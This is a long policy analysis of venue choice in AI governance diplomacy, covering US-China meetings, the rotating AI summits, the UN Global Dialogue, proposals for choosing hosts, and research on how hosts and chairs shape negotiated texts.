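No written statement after the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come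 to rely on a machine's recommendations.

Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalls. Their agreement was narrower but easier to define, and they reached it in Lima, during a summit that Peru was hosting. Leaders therefore do not need to meet in one of their own countries to agree on such a principle.

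While he was in Shenzhen, Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports, though he conceded that "we have to watch it". He was willing to discuss guardrails with Xi but did not want an international body to set them.

### Miami, December 2026

Trump and Xi plan to meet a fourth time at the summit of the G20, a group of major economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News two weeks beforehand that Xi would come, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty (*Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). AI will have to compete for time there, because tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, also appear to be left to the Miami meeting, according to AsiaOne.

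If Xi attends, each country will have hosted twice in 2026. This balance is partly luck, because China's turn to host APEC and the United States' turn to host the G20 fell in the same year. Other countries will host both summits in 2027, so Trump and Xi will have to arrange state visits if they want to keep alternating.

The incident channel is weak evidence for meeting in capitals because it has the same selection problem as the Cold War summits. The timetable is better evidence, since the planned talks and the New York meeting both fell shortly before Xi's visit.

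### Working on the rival's ground

A visiting leader has less control over publicity, not only over security. Ordoñez (2026) reports in *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin* that Trump took no formal questions from the press in Shenzhen, although presidents normally do on foreign trips. Ordoñez does not blame the Chinese hosts for this. China's account of the talks was public on the day of the meeting, but reporters could not question Trump about his account until he was back in Washington.

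The fear that a visit looks like a concession is less convincing, because commentators can accuse a host of weakness just as easily. Washington hosted the September meeting, but Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed beforehand that it had called for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

Supporters can also reply that a delegation has its embassy and its own security staff to protect it, as it would in Geneva. This argument is stronger for presidents than for the officials who would run an AI dialogue. Officials come more often, stay longer and carry more technical detail, so the host's intelligence service has more to gain from spying on them.

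### Personal relations and trade disputes

The results of leaders' meetings depend heavily on who the leaders are. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. An AI agreement that relies on their relationship might not survive a change of president.

One reply is that the visits have created bodies that officials can run without the leaders. Wang made this argument about the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment, which Trump and Xi set up in Beijing. She doubted that such boards would necessarily create trust, but thought they could make it harder for either side to break the truce on a whim. The Chinese commerce ministry said the Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, so a body that leaders create in a capital may not need a venue for its routine business. The AI dialogue could also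 meet by video to discuss matters that neither side minds the other's spies hearing.

Trade disputes are a harder problem. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, reported that American officials expected the talks to focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement. They also said Trump would not raise the scandal around Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a woman alleged to be a Chinese spy. Beijing denied the allegation. Ker Gibbs, a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, predicted that the scandal would "be in the room" anyway. The hour-long talks also had to cover Iran, farm exports and Taiwan, which left little time to define human control of a weapon.

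George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might build trust by starting with something easy. Quick results on soybeans may keep the leaders meeting long enough to get to AI, but they may also let both leaders claim success without discussing it.

Supporters of meeting in capitals could answer that a broad agenda allows bargains. A government that would refuse an AI limit on its merits might accept it in return for lower tariffs, and only leaders can trade one for the other. The argument is reasonable, but Bessent described no such bargain in his account of Shenzhen.

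### Countries without a seat

Meetings between the two main powers exclude everyone else. Taiwan is the clearest case, because its chipmaker TSMC supplies the industry in the United States and much of the world. Feifei Hung of the Asia Society warned in DigiChina's forum that Taiwan's fate increasingly depends on negotiations it is not part of. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", according to Xinhua. Moving the talks to Geneva would not get Taiwan included, since it is not a member of the United Nations and China would object to its presence anywhere.

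Other countries have a stronger case that the venue matters. The leading powers invite them, but on the host's terms. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the global South, at its World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Those governments took part as China's partners, and some governments would prefer not to be seen that way.

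An agreement between the United States and China could protect third countries even if they had no say in it. For example, neighbouring countries also benefit if an incident channel stops a cyberattack from turning into a war. A small group can also agree faster than 88 governments and organisations, and others can join later.

But joining later means accepting a text that two other governments wrote, and Trump's speech in Shenzhen gives little sign that he wants to extend the guardrails to anyone else. Small states also gain nothing from reciprocity, because Washington and Beijing can take turns hosting but small states would always be visitors at their meetings.

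## The case for rotating hosts and for United Nations seats

Rotating the role of host would let some small states hold the summit themselves, and meeting at the United Nations would let small states attend with the same formal rights as the United States and China. The argument for both arrangements is that a few countries build the most capable AI systems but people everywhere live with the effects, so those few countries should not also control the venue.

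According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the UN argued at the opening of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 that countries with advanced AI sectors have shaped most of the existing rules, while those most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Dialogue was the first to give "every country a seat at the table".

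Swiss President Parmelin had the same concern when he urged smaller states to organise. According to Reuters, he cited Apertus, an AI project led by the Swiss university EPFL, as an example of cooperation. But small states can build AI together without hosting a summit, so supporters of rotation also have to show that hosting matters.

### What India and the United Arab Emirates wanted

India presented its summit as a change of perspective. *About Summit*, on the Indian government's IndiaAI summit website, said it would be the first global AI summit in the global South. Prime Minister Modi said at the opening that AI had to become a tool for inclusion and empowerment, particularly for the global South (PMINDIA, *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). India also wanted to act as a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026).

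The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw counted 118 participating countries at India's summit, according to The Statesman's *‘First AI summit in Global South,’ says Vaishnaw*. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo on how to run the summits, reports that Britain invited only 28 participants to Bletchley Park. But France had already expected more than 90 countries in Paris, so attendance began to grow under a rich European host. A host's willingness to invite more countries may matter more than its location.

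The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit in 2027 and host its own in 2028. The state news agency, WAM, gave the country's position as a global technology hub as one reason for hosting (*UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit*, 2026). The government also wants to build capacity in developing countries and help write international AI policy.

Like Switzerland, both governments therefore hoped to raise their own standing as well as to speak for others. This motive is not in itself an objection to rotation, but it means that rotation favours middle powers with money and ambition over the countries that have had the least say. The six hosts chosen so far, including those for 2027 and 2028, alternate between Europe and Asia, and none is in Africa or the Americas.

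### How the UN Global Dialogue chooses its seats

The UN does not have to search for a willing host for its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution of 26 August 2025 that created the Dialogue, set it to meet every year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Each meeting takes place alongside an existing UN conference. The Geneva meeting accompanied AI for Good, and the New York meeting on 3 and 4 May 2027 will accompany a forum on science, technology and innovation, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

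The country where the Dialogue meets does not chair it. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write the summary. El Salvador and Estonia provided the co-chairs for Geneva, and Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will provide them for New York. Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people and could hardly host a summit the size of Geneva's, but its ambassador can help lead a meeting in New York.

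Fixed seats also make attendance cheaper. Nearly every UN member has a permanent mission in New York and most have one in Geneva, so a small government can send a diplomat who already lives there. The United Nations counted delegations from 163 countries at the first Dialogue, well above India's count for New Delhi. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that more than 4,000 people took part.

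However, the UN General Assembly excluded military AI from the Dialogue, so governments could not use it to work out the understanding on human control of weapons that Bessent described after Shenzhen. Guterres told the opening session that the same models and chips had already moved onto the battlefield, Donmez reported. The Assembly also gave the Dialogue no new budget. Poorer delegations depend on voluntary contributions for travel support, although these contributions have to be public.

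Neither seat is in the global South, and New York is in a leading AI power. When the Dialogue meets there, the United States controls who can enter, and visas for UN meetings in the city have caused disputes before. A country that wants neutral ground therefore gets it only every other year. That alternation is not guaranteed to continue, because the Assembly named seats only for 2026 and 2027 and left the Dialogue's continuation to a review in September 2027.

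### What is wrong with choosing hosts case by case

The AI summit series has no comparable rules. An Indian official described the process as "putting your handkerchief on a bus seat to reserve it", according to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland expected to host 2027 AI Summit, announcement likely on Thursday*. The official said that the first country to show interest negotiates with the others in line, and that the current host has little to do with it. But the Swiss departments had told their cabinet that India would decide on the 2027 host.

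Hindustan Times also reported that Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates had competed for that year. Switzerland hosts first and the Emirates co-chair before their own turn, which looks like a compromise between the two. The case for written rules is strong because outsiders cannot tell who arranged this, and officials from two of the governments involved disagree about who decides.

Velasco and colleagues argue that without a predictable procedure, governments struggle to plan across several summits, and preparation varies from one host to the next. Hosts also differ in money, contacts and expertise. Britain and South Korea knew a great deal about the safety of advanced AI, but later hosts might not. The current system depends heavily on each new host's ability to organise a complicated event quickly and win commitments from attendees.

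The memo has 30 authors from universities, research institutes and Google DeepMind. They include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Henry de Zoete, one of the main authors, led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit. Authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation, so the memo is not evidence that Bengio or Xue supports a particular hosting rule. The memo also predates the Paris summit of February 2025, so it does not take account of what happened there or in New Delhi.

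They acknowledge that flexibility helped the first summits, because each host could shape the event around its own interests and so had a reason to involve its leaders. Stricter rules could weaken that incentive.

### Four ways to choose a host

Velasco and colleagues compare four models. In all of them, a core group of leading AI countries would manage the decision.

| Model | How it works | Benefits | Costs | Examples they give |
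|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | Core countries take turns on a set schedule | Predictable; equal chances to host; hosts can help each other | Quality varies with the host's resources; a country's turn may not suit the topic or its readiness | G7, G20 |
| Bidding | Countries present plans and the core group votes | Competition encourages new ideas; winners have money and commitment | Favours rich countries; can cause political disputes; focus may shift | UN climate conferences |
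| Regional groups | Regions take turns | Wider representation; shared burden | Regions differ in capacity and interests; quality and focus may vary | G20, UN climate conferences |
| Joint hosting | Two or more countries share the work | Shared costs; can pair rich and poor countries; some continuity | More coordination; deadlock if the hosts disagree | Seoul, with Britain |

Each of the first three models avoids a problem that another creates. Fixed rotation gives a country its turn whether or not it is ready to host. Bidding selects countries that are ready, but the same few may keep winning. Regional turns spread hosting more widely, though a region may have no strong candidate when its year comes.

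The memo therefore combines bidding with regional turns. When a region's turn came, core countries in that region would submit bids, and the whole core group would choose the host by vote two years before the summit. The winner would join a formal troika with the current and previous hosts, and the three would plan a shared agenda over several years.

Velasco and colleagues borrow the troika from the G20, where it passes on knowledge without a permanent institution. The troika loses knowledge when people leave and records go missing, so Velasco and colleagues also recommend keeping a small team in place from one summit to the next. They warn that the largest of the three hosts could dominate the other two.

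The series has moved partway toward this proposal without adopting it. An informal troika exists, and the Emirates will help to lead the summit before their own. Hosts are also getting more notice. India had a year between the announcement in Paris and its summit, Switzerland has 16 months, and the Emirates have about two years or more. The series still has no defined group of countries with the right to vote.

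### Neutral venues or leading AI states

Velasco and colleagues recommend favouring neutral venues when choosing hosts, because neutrality helps to ensure that the major AI powers attend. But they also recommend that only members of the core group be eligible to host, which is hard to combine with a preference for neutral venues.

The tentative list for the core group has 16 members. Seven are European: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the European Union itself. Seven are in Asia and the Pacific: Australia, China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The other two are the United States and Canada. The United States and China are the main rivals, and ten of the other members are US treaty allies. The EU is not a state, so only India, Singapore and the Emirates remain as possible neutral hosts. Even these three might not satisfy both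 rivals, since India has a border dispute with China and the Emirates work closely with the United States on defence.

Switzerland is the only one of the six hosts chosen so far that is not on the list, and it has the strongest tradition of neutrality among them. The list is not final, and Switzerland could argue that it qualifies, since the proposed criteria include expert talent and regulation as well as national AI capabilities. But it would have to persuade the core group to admit it before it could bid.

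The rule also conflicts with regional rotation. Velasco and colleagues mention Africa as a possible region, but their list includes no African or Latin American country, so if Africa's turn came, no country in the region could bid. They recommend regional rotation only "when feasible", which avoids the conflict by letting the core group skip a region.

A looser definition of neutrality would ease the problem. If a host counts as neutral as long as both the United States and China will attend, then Britain, a close American ally, qualified in 2023. This definition would let most countries on the list host, but visiting delegations would lose the protection they seek from a host with no ties to their rival. A simpler remedy would be to let any country bid while the core group votes. The leading AI states could then reject a host they distrusted, and Switzerland, Kenya or Brazil could still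 apply.

### How the G7, the G20 and the climate conferences do it

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, rotates hosting in a fixed order. Each country knows well in advance when it will host, can afford the event, and doesn't have to campaign for it. A fixed order suits a small group better than a large one, because at one summit a year, a core group of 16 would need 16 years for each member to host once.

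The G20 has more members, and they are more varied, so it sorts them into groups, most of them regional. The presidency passes from one group to the next, and the countries in each group agree on which of them will take it. This makes it less likely that one region will host several times in a row, and it lets a country wait if it is not ready to host.

The UN's five regional groups take turns hosting the UN climate conferences, and countries offer to host when their group's turn comes. Velasco and colleagues therefore cite these conferences as an example of both bidding and regional turns. If no other country hosts, the conference can meet in Bonn, where its secretariat is based. In 2017, Fiji presided over the conference in Bonn because the country was too small to accommodate it at home.

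If a regional system requires every country in the region to agree on the candidate, one government can block a neighbour over an unrelated dispute. The vote that Velasco and colleagues propose would remove this veto, since the whole core group would decide. But it would also let countries from other regions choose between, say, India and Singapore, which weakens the idea that each region has its own turn.

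All three systems depend on a defined membership, which the AI summits lack. The G7 and the G20 have known members and the climate conferences have the parties to a treaty, but each AI summit has only the guests its host invites. Governments would first have to agree on who belongs to the core group, which is probably harder than choosing the next host. Velasco and colleagues accept that deciding which countries count as leaders in AI is not straightforward.

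### Uneven capacity and drifting focus

Joint hosting is one response to critics who worry that rotation will lead to some poorly organised summits. Britain helped South Korea with the Seoul summit, and India shared the chair in Paris. But these arrangements are improvised too. A Swiss official told Hindustan Times that the Paris arrangement was "a last-minute decision", and India did not repeat it in New Delhi. Fiji's arrangement is a more dependable solution because it lets one country lead a conference while another provides the building, police and hotels.

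The objection about focus is more serious. The Bletchley Park summit focused on the dangers of the most capable AI systems. By New Delhi the emphasis had moved to spreading AI's benefits, which *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called a decisive shift. Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins* reported that critics feared the Indian summit would become a spectacle if the technology served only power and profit. When each new host adds its own priorities, the summit may not return to the commitments made at the previous one.

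Supporters of rotation can answer that the original focus was too narrow and that the New Delhi summit corrected this. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that AI's greatest impact will come from how it reaches farmers, students, small businesses and health workers.

The consultations before the UN Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals, lend this reply some support. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to rank help with skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first. A meeting that gives every government an equal voice is therefore likely to spend less time on the dangers of advanced AI, whichever country hosts it. People who consider those dangers most urgent have a reason to prefer a smaller group.

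Velasco and colleagues try to satisfy both sides by splitting the summit into two tracks. In one, the core group would set the agenda and work on advanced AI with the leading AI companies. In the other, the host would invite a wider range of countries to discuss uses of AI in the public interest. This would protect the summit's original focus, but it would also exclude most countries from the talks on the systems that the leading powers are building. A government that wants a say over those systems would gain little from joining the other track.

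### Can 193 states agree?

An equal seat matters less if the meeting cannot decide anything. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, conceded that agreement among the UN's 193 members was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). The inclusiveness that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes it harder to agree on more than the minimum that every member will accept (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026).

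Baerbock answered that countries can act together before a global framework exists, as coalitions from several regions have done on climate change and human rights, Donmez reported. A coalition would then look for more members at the UN. That is a reasonable role for the UN, but it implies that the first agreement will probably come from a smaller meeting.

The second Dialogue will test how much a universal meeting can settle. The co-chairs must hold intergovernmental talks on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into the September 2027 review. Reaching these understandings should be much easier than agreeing on a treaty, but still difficult. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs noted after the first session that governments disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutional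 forms of AI governance.

Countries with equal seats also still have unequal means. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs' summary describes persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills that affect which countries can develop and govern AI. Companies also have influence at UN venues. After the Dialogue, the UN launched an AI for Good commission that includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Stokel-Walker reported that it has no civil society members, and critics protested in an open letter.

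### American opposition

Trump's rejection in Shenzhen of "globalist regulation" is a particular problem for the UN. If the United States ignored the Dialogue, the other governments would be discussing systems built by companies they have little power over. High attendance at meetings in Geneva and New York could not make up for that.

Supporters can reply that the Dialogue does not regulate anything. The General Assembly described it as a platform for discussion and asked the scientific panel for reports that are relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". A government that opposes global rules can therefore attend without accepting any. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus in August 2025, when Trump was already in office, so the United States did not force a vote on it.

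This reply has a drawback, since limiting what the Dialogue can decide makes it easier for Washington to tolerate but also makes an equal seat worth less to everyone else. Schneider offered a way to handle this in New Delhi, when he argued that no single institution could solve all of AI's problems. The UN could give every country a hearing, the rotating summits could seek commitments from companies and willing governments, and the United States and China could handle incidents between themselves. Small states would then have a voice at the UN and the summits, but not in the talks between the countries that build the most powerful systems.

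## How far a host shapes the agenda, the guest list and the text

All three positions on where to meet depend on how much a host can influence the result. If hosts have little influence, governments can choose one based on cost and convenience, and a small state gains little from hosting except prestige. If a host can shape what governments discuss and sign, summits in Washington, Beijing, Geneva and Abu Dhabi would turn out differently, and rivals have good reason to argue over the choice.

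### What a host can do

The host of an AI summit sets the agenda, picks the guests, drafts the text, chairs the meetings, fixes the date and names things. Some of these powers are much stronger than others.

The host's agenda determines what other governments prepare for. Ministries send specialists in the listed topics and instruct them on those. Delegates can raise another subject in a speech, but few will have the authority to agree to anything on it.

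The guest list affects the text because every government that joins a negotiation brings demands and objections. Velasco and colleagues list several ways to select participants, from letting the host decide to opening the meeting to every country. The AI summits have mostly left the choice to the host, who can invite a few governments that already agree in order to get a detailed text, or invite a hundred to show broad support and accept vaguer wording.

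The host has another advantage because its officials usually write the first draft of the declaration, collect comments and decide how to reconcile them. A sentence stays in unless a delegation objects, and getting it removed takes time and goodwill. The host can also publish a summary in its own name without anyone else's consent, as Britain did after the Bletchley Park summit in addition to the agreed declaration.

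The date can also matter. France held its summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House, so it had to win over a new American administration. If the summit had been in December, France would have dealt with Joe Biden's officials instead.

Naming the summit is the easiest of these powers to use, since the host can choose whatever name it likes. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. A name doesn't bind anyone, though ministries and companies may consider it when deciding whom to send.

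### Bargaining on home ground

Some of a host's advantage may come simply from being at home. *Location in negotiation* (Brown and Baer, 2011) tested this idea in three experiments. According to *Playing hardball in negotiations*, a news release from Baer's university, Washington University in St. Louis, some students became "residents" of a private office. They received a key and had 20 minutes to make the office their own by choosing a chair and posters, putting their name outside and writing their schedule on a board. Each resident then bargained with a visiting student over the price of a pound of coffee. The visitor believed that the resident had a lasting claim to the office.

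Residents got better deals than visitors. Baer expects people negotiating on home ground to claim 60 to 160% more value than their visitors, which would be roughly 62 to 72% of the total if the two sides were dividing a fixed gain.

The experiment also included neutral participants, who believed that the other person had merely arrived a little earlier. They did worse than residents but better than visitors, so having one's own place seems to help and being a guest seems to hurt. But "neutral" here describes what participants believed about the office, whereas supporters of neutral ground recommend meeting in a third place.

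In the second experiment, students filled in a questionnaire about their confidence before they bargained, and differences in confidence explained part of the residents' advantage. In the third, visitors took a fake assessment and heard that they were skilled negotiators. This boost to their confidence helped to eliminate the home advantage, so a delegation might gain as much from good preparation as from a change of venue.

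A student bargaining over coffee resembles a delegate only loosely. The student decides alone, on a single price, and whatever the seller gains the buyer loses. A delegate works under instructions, and ministers who are not at the venue must approve any large concession. Governments also negotiate many points at once, and both sides can gain by trading one for another. Experienced diplomats are also probably harder to unsettle than students. The experiments are more relevant to small delegations, since a minister with two advisers who faces a large, well-briefed host team may feel much like a visitor.

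The consultancy Influence at Work cites the experiments when it advises negotiators to host whenever they can and to insist on at least a neutral location. For governments, this advice goes further than the evidence, and two rivals cannot both host the same talks.

### How chairs gain influence

A summit host usually chairs the meeting too, and chairing probably matters more than providing the venue. In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, Tallberg (2006) offers a theory of why governments give chairs so much power and how chairs can use it to their own advantage.

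Governments need a chair because large negotiations go wrong in predictable ways. The agenda becomes overcrowded. To protect their bargaining position, governments hide what they would accept, so they may miss a deal they would all prefer to no deal. The chair puts the agenda in order, hears in private what each government would accept, and writes a single text to replace the competing proposals. The group may also need the chair to represent it to outsiders. In Tallberg's words, the chair has unusual control over "who gets to say what, when, how and to what effect".

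Suppose three governments are negotiating how strict a rule on reporting AI incidents should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. One would accept anything from 0 to 6, another anything from 3 to 8, and another anything from 4 to 10. All three can accept a rule between 4 and 6, but only the chair has heard all their limits. A chair who wants strict reporting proposes 6, a chair who wants lax reporting proposes 4, and either proposal passes. Either chair would have helped the group reach a deal while moving the outcome toward the chair's own preference.

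The decision rule limits how much a chair can shape the outcome. In this example, the chair can choose only between 4 and 6 if all three governments must agree, but anything from 3 to 8 could pass if two were enough. Tallberg therefore expects chairs to have less influence over the content of agreements that need everyone's consent.

Governments at AI summits negotiate toward a common text, but the host can publish it with whichever governments agree to sign. The host can therefore keep a sentence that a powerful guest rejects if it is willing to lose that guest's signature.

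Tallberg also expects governments to tolerate a self-interested chair more readily when the job rotates, because each of them will get a turn. This applies poorly to the AI summits because most guests can't expect a turn. When governments elect a chair, he expects them to pick a country with moderate or weak views on the subject, or to limit the chair's freedom, for example by appointing co-chairs who watch each other. The UN's Global Dialogue has co-chairs.

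Tallberg also sets out a rival theory, in which chairs mostly try to be impartial because other governments expect it. A chair who breaks that expectation loses trust, and with it the ability to persuade. The two theories predict different behaviour, so choosing between them requires evidence.

### How much chairs gain in the European Union

The best data come from the Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate laws. The country that chairs the Council, called the Presidency, changes every six months. Jean-Louis Dewost, a former head of the Council's legal service, described the job as a responsibility without power.

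In *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, Tallberg concluded from six case studies of EU Presidencies between 1999 and 2002 that the country in the chair could steer results in its own favour. He concluded that talks on security, trade and the environment outside the EU followed the same pattern. For the case studies, he picked disputes in which the chair's views were at one end of the range, and asked whether the result would have been the same with another country in charge. A chair's influence is easier to trace in such disputes, but choosing them makes his cases a poor guide to how often an ordinary chair gets its way.

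In *The Council Presidency*, Warntjen (2008) measured the effect of holding the chair on 94 contested issues in EU laws that were under negotiation around 1999 and 2000. He used a data set of 1,381 member state positions on those issues, and bargaining models to predict each outcome as if the chair had no special advantage. He counted a country as successful if the actual outcome was closer to its position than the predicted outcome was.

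In the model of hard bargaining, an ordinary country without the support of the European Commission, the EU's executive, had an estimated 14.5% chance of success. Holding the chair when the law was finally adopted raised that chance to 30.8%. These estimates are based on the 1,041 positions for which Warntjen had complete information.

Holding the chair doubled a country's chance of doing better than predicted, but only to about three in ten. Countries that held the chair only at earlier stages gained no clear advantage once Warntjen took other factors into account. The Commission's support helped a country about as much as the chair did. Warntjen counted only whether a country beat the prediction, so his results don't show how much it gained.

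Thomson's *The council presidency in the European Union* and Schalk and colleagues' *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making* (2007) also found that countries benefit from holding the chair at the end of negotiations. But all three studies use the same data set, so they do not independently confirm one another.

A summit host always chairs the stage at which these researchers found an effect, when governments settle the final text. But EU laws are binding and often pass by majority vote, whereas a summit declaration is not binding and any government can decline to sign it. The EU figures are therefore better evidence that chairs can have influence than of how much influence an AI summit host has.

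### Choosing topics is easier than choosing words

*The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Häge, 2019) reviews this research and separates a chair's power over the schedule from its power over the text. Other governments readily accept that a chair will give more time to its favourite topics, because they lose little by it and the next chair can do the same. They have more reason to resist when a chair uses the text to favour itself.

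When Britain took the EU chair in 1992, it had serious objections to a law on working time. According to a study that Häge cites, it stalled the talks instead of trying to rewrite the law. Another study found that countries with low workplace safety standards scheduled fewer meetings on the subject while they held the chair. If AI summits work in a similar way, a new host will probably change the topics quickly but have more trouble changing what governments commit to.

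A host's competence can also affect whether talks succeed. The UN climate summit in Copenhagen broke down in 2009, and governments reached agreement in Cancún a year later. *The 'power of process'* argues that countries' power and interests had barely changed, and that much of the improvement came from the host and the UN managing the talks differently. The year between the summits also gave governments time to absorb the failure, which may have made them easier to manage.

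Blavoukos and Bourantonis (2005), in *The Chair in the UN Context*, found that UN chairs can greatly affect the outcome, but only with political support and within the limits of their institution. They studied three cases in which the chair was particularly influential, so their findings probably overstate what most chairs achieve.

### From safety to action to impact

The AI summits fit Häge's distinction fairly well. Britain focused on dangers and India on benefits, but the shift came in steps. South Korea added the opportunities of advanced AI to the agenda, and France opened separate tracks on subjects such as the future of work, and innovation and culture, as Velasco and colleagues describe.

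| Summit | Official name | Countries taking part | Support for the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28, plus the EU | All of them, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | About as many as at Bletchley Park | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement; China did not |
| Paris, 2025 | AI Action Summit | More than 90 expected | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain |
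| New Delhi, 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 118, by India's count | 88 countries and international organisations |

The agenda and the guest list probably reinforced each other. A host that wants to discuss jobs, culture and farming has a reason to invite countries without advanced AI companies, and those countries then ask for more time on the subjects that affect them. Velasco and colleagues warned before the Paris summit that a wider scope could also bring in many more technology companies and draw the talks into older disputes, such as how to regulate social media.

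The Bletchley Park summit comes closest to an experiment on how guest lists affect a text. China joined the declaration, but a smaller group without China reached the second day's agreement on testing. The host, venue and week were the same, so the smaller guest list plausibly explains why the second agreement could be more specific. But that group also had a narrower subject, and the companies had come ready to discuss it.

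### What lasted from one host to the next

The wording of summit statements changed within six months. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul, ministers still discussed severe risks, but put innovation and inclusivity beside safety in the title of their statement.

In Paris, the signatories called their text a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI "for People and the Planet". Their priorities included wider access to AI, the future of work and the environment. They praised the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not repeat the warning of catastrophic harm.

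Summit work that had its own staff or a deadline lasted longer than work that had neither. The Bletchley Park summit led to an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. His team finished an interim version for the Seoul summit, a full edition for Paris and another for New Delhi. The report has continued under four hosts with very different priorities, probably because a separate team writes it.

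At the Seoul summit, companies promised to present their risk management plans at the next summit, in Paris, so South Korea and Britain had in effect placed an item on France's agenda. A host that wants its priorities to outlast its summit should attach them to a date or a team, because the next host can easily leave out a paragraph in the declaration.

### Signatures that France could not get

France had wide control over the agenda and the guest list in Paris, but its most important guests, the United States and Britain, refused to sign the text. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. In his summit speech, US Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI.

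France could publish its declaration without the United States and Britain because it did not need every participant's consent. Otherwise, it would have had to find wording that both countries could accept, or end the summit without a declaration. Their absence still weakened the declaration, because many of the leading AI companies are American and Britain had started the summit series, and about 60 signatures from other countries could not make up for that.

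China had done something similar in Seoul, where it attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement. So both leading AI powers have declined a summit text as guests. China declined one from a close American ally, and the United States declined one from a host that had worked hard to include China and many other countries.

### The "super intelligence" dispute

A host has even less control over names when the guest publishes its own account. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the American fact sheet's name for the new talks, the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term.

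China did not confirm that it had agreed to this. Its foreign ministry said it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", Mint reported. The ministry itself announced a dialogue on AI. It added that countries could discuss the matter further and seek consensus as the technology develops, which implies they had not yet reached one. Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting in November still referred to AI.

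The reply was polite to the host and left China's vocabulary unchanged. In Washington, China could accept the talks and keep its own name for them, whereas at a large summit, a guest that dislikes the host's wording has to negotiate a change or withhold its signature.

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, while Trump uses the term for AI in general. The American fact sheet describes the new channel as one for "SI incidents" without defining them, and Berkowitz reports that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If a fairly ordinary AI tool shut down a hospital network, officials who wanted to avoid notifying the other side could argue that it was not an SI incident.

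The American side also tried to limit the scope of the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. He could have written the same thing after a summit in Beijing, so this limit reflects American policy more than the choice of host.

### Separating the host from everything else

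Other things besides the host changed between the Bletchley Park and New Delhi summits. Voters replaced the governments of Britain and the United States before the Paris summit, and AI companies released far more capable models throughout the period. Many more governments also began to use AI and to want a share of its benefits.

Britain's behaviour shows how much changed besides the host. Within days of the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, although it was not hosting a summit at the time. The name dropped the word "safety", which Britain had put in the title of the first summit.

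The agenda had already widened by the Seoul summit in May 2024, when Biden and British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak were still in office and Britain was helping to run the event. The change of host can therefore explain the wider agenda, while a change of government in Washington or London cannot. The guests may also have contributed, since they had had six months since the previous summit to ask for more than a discussion of dangers.

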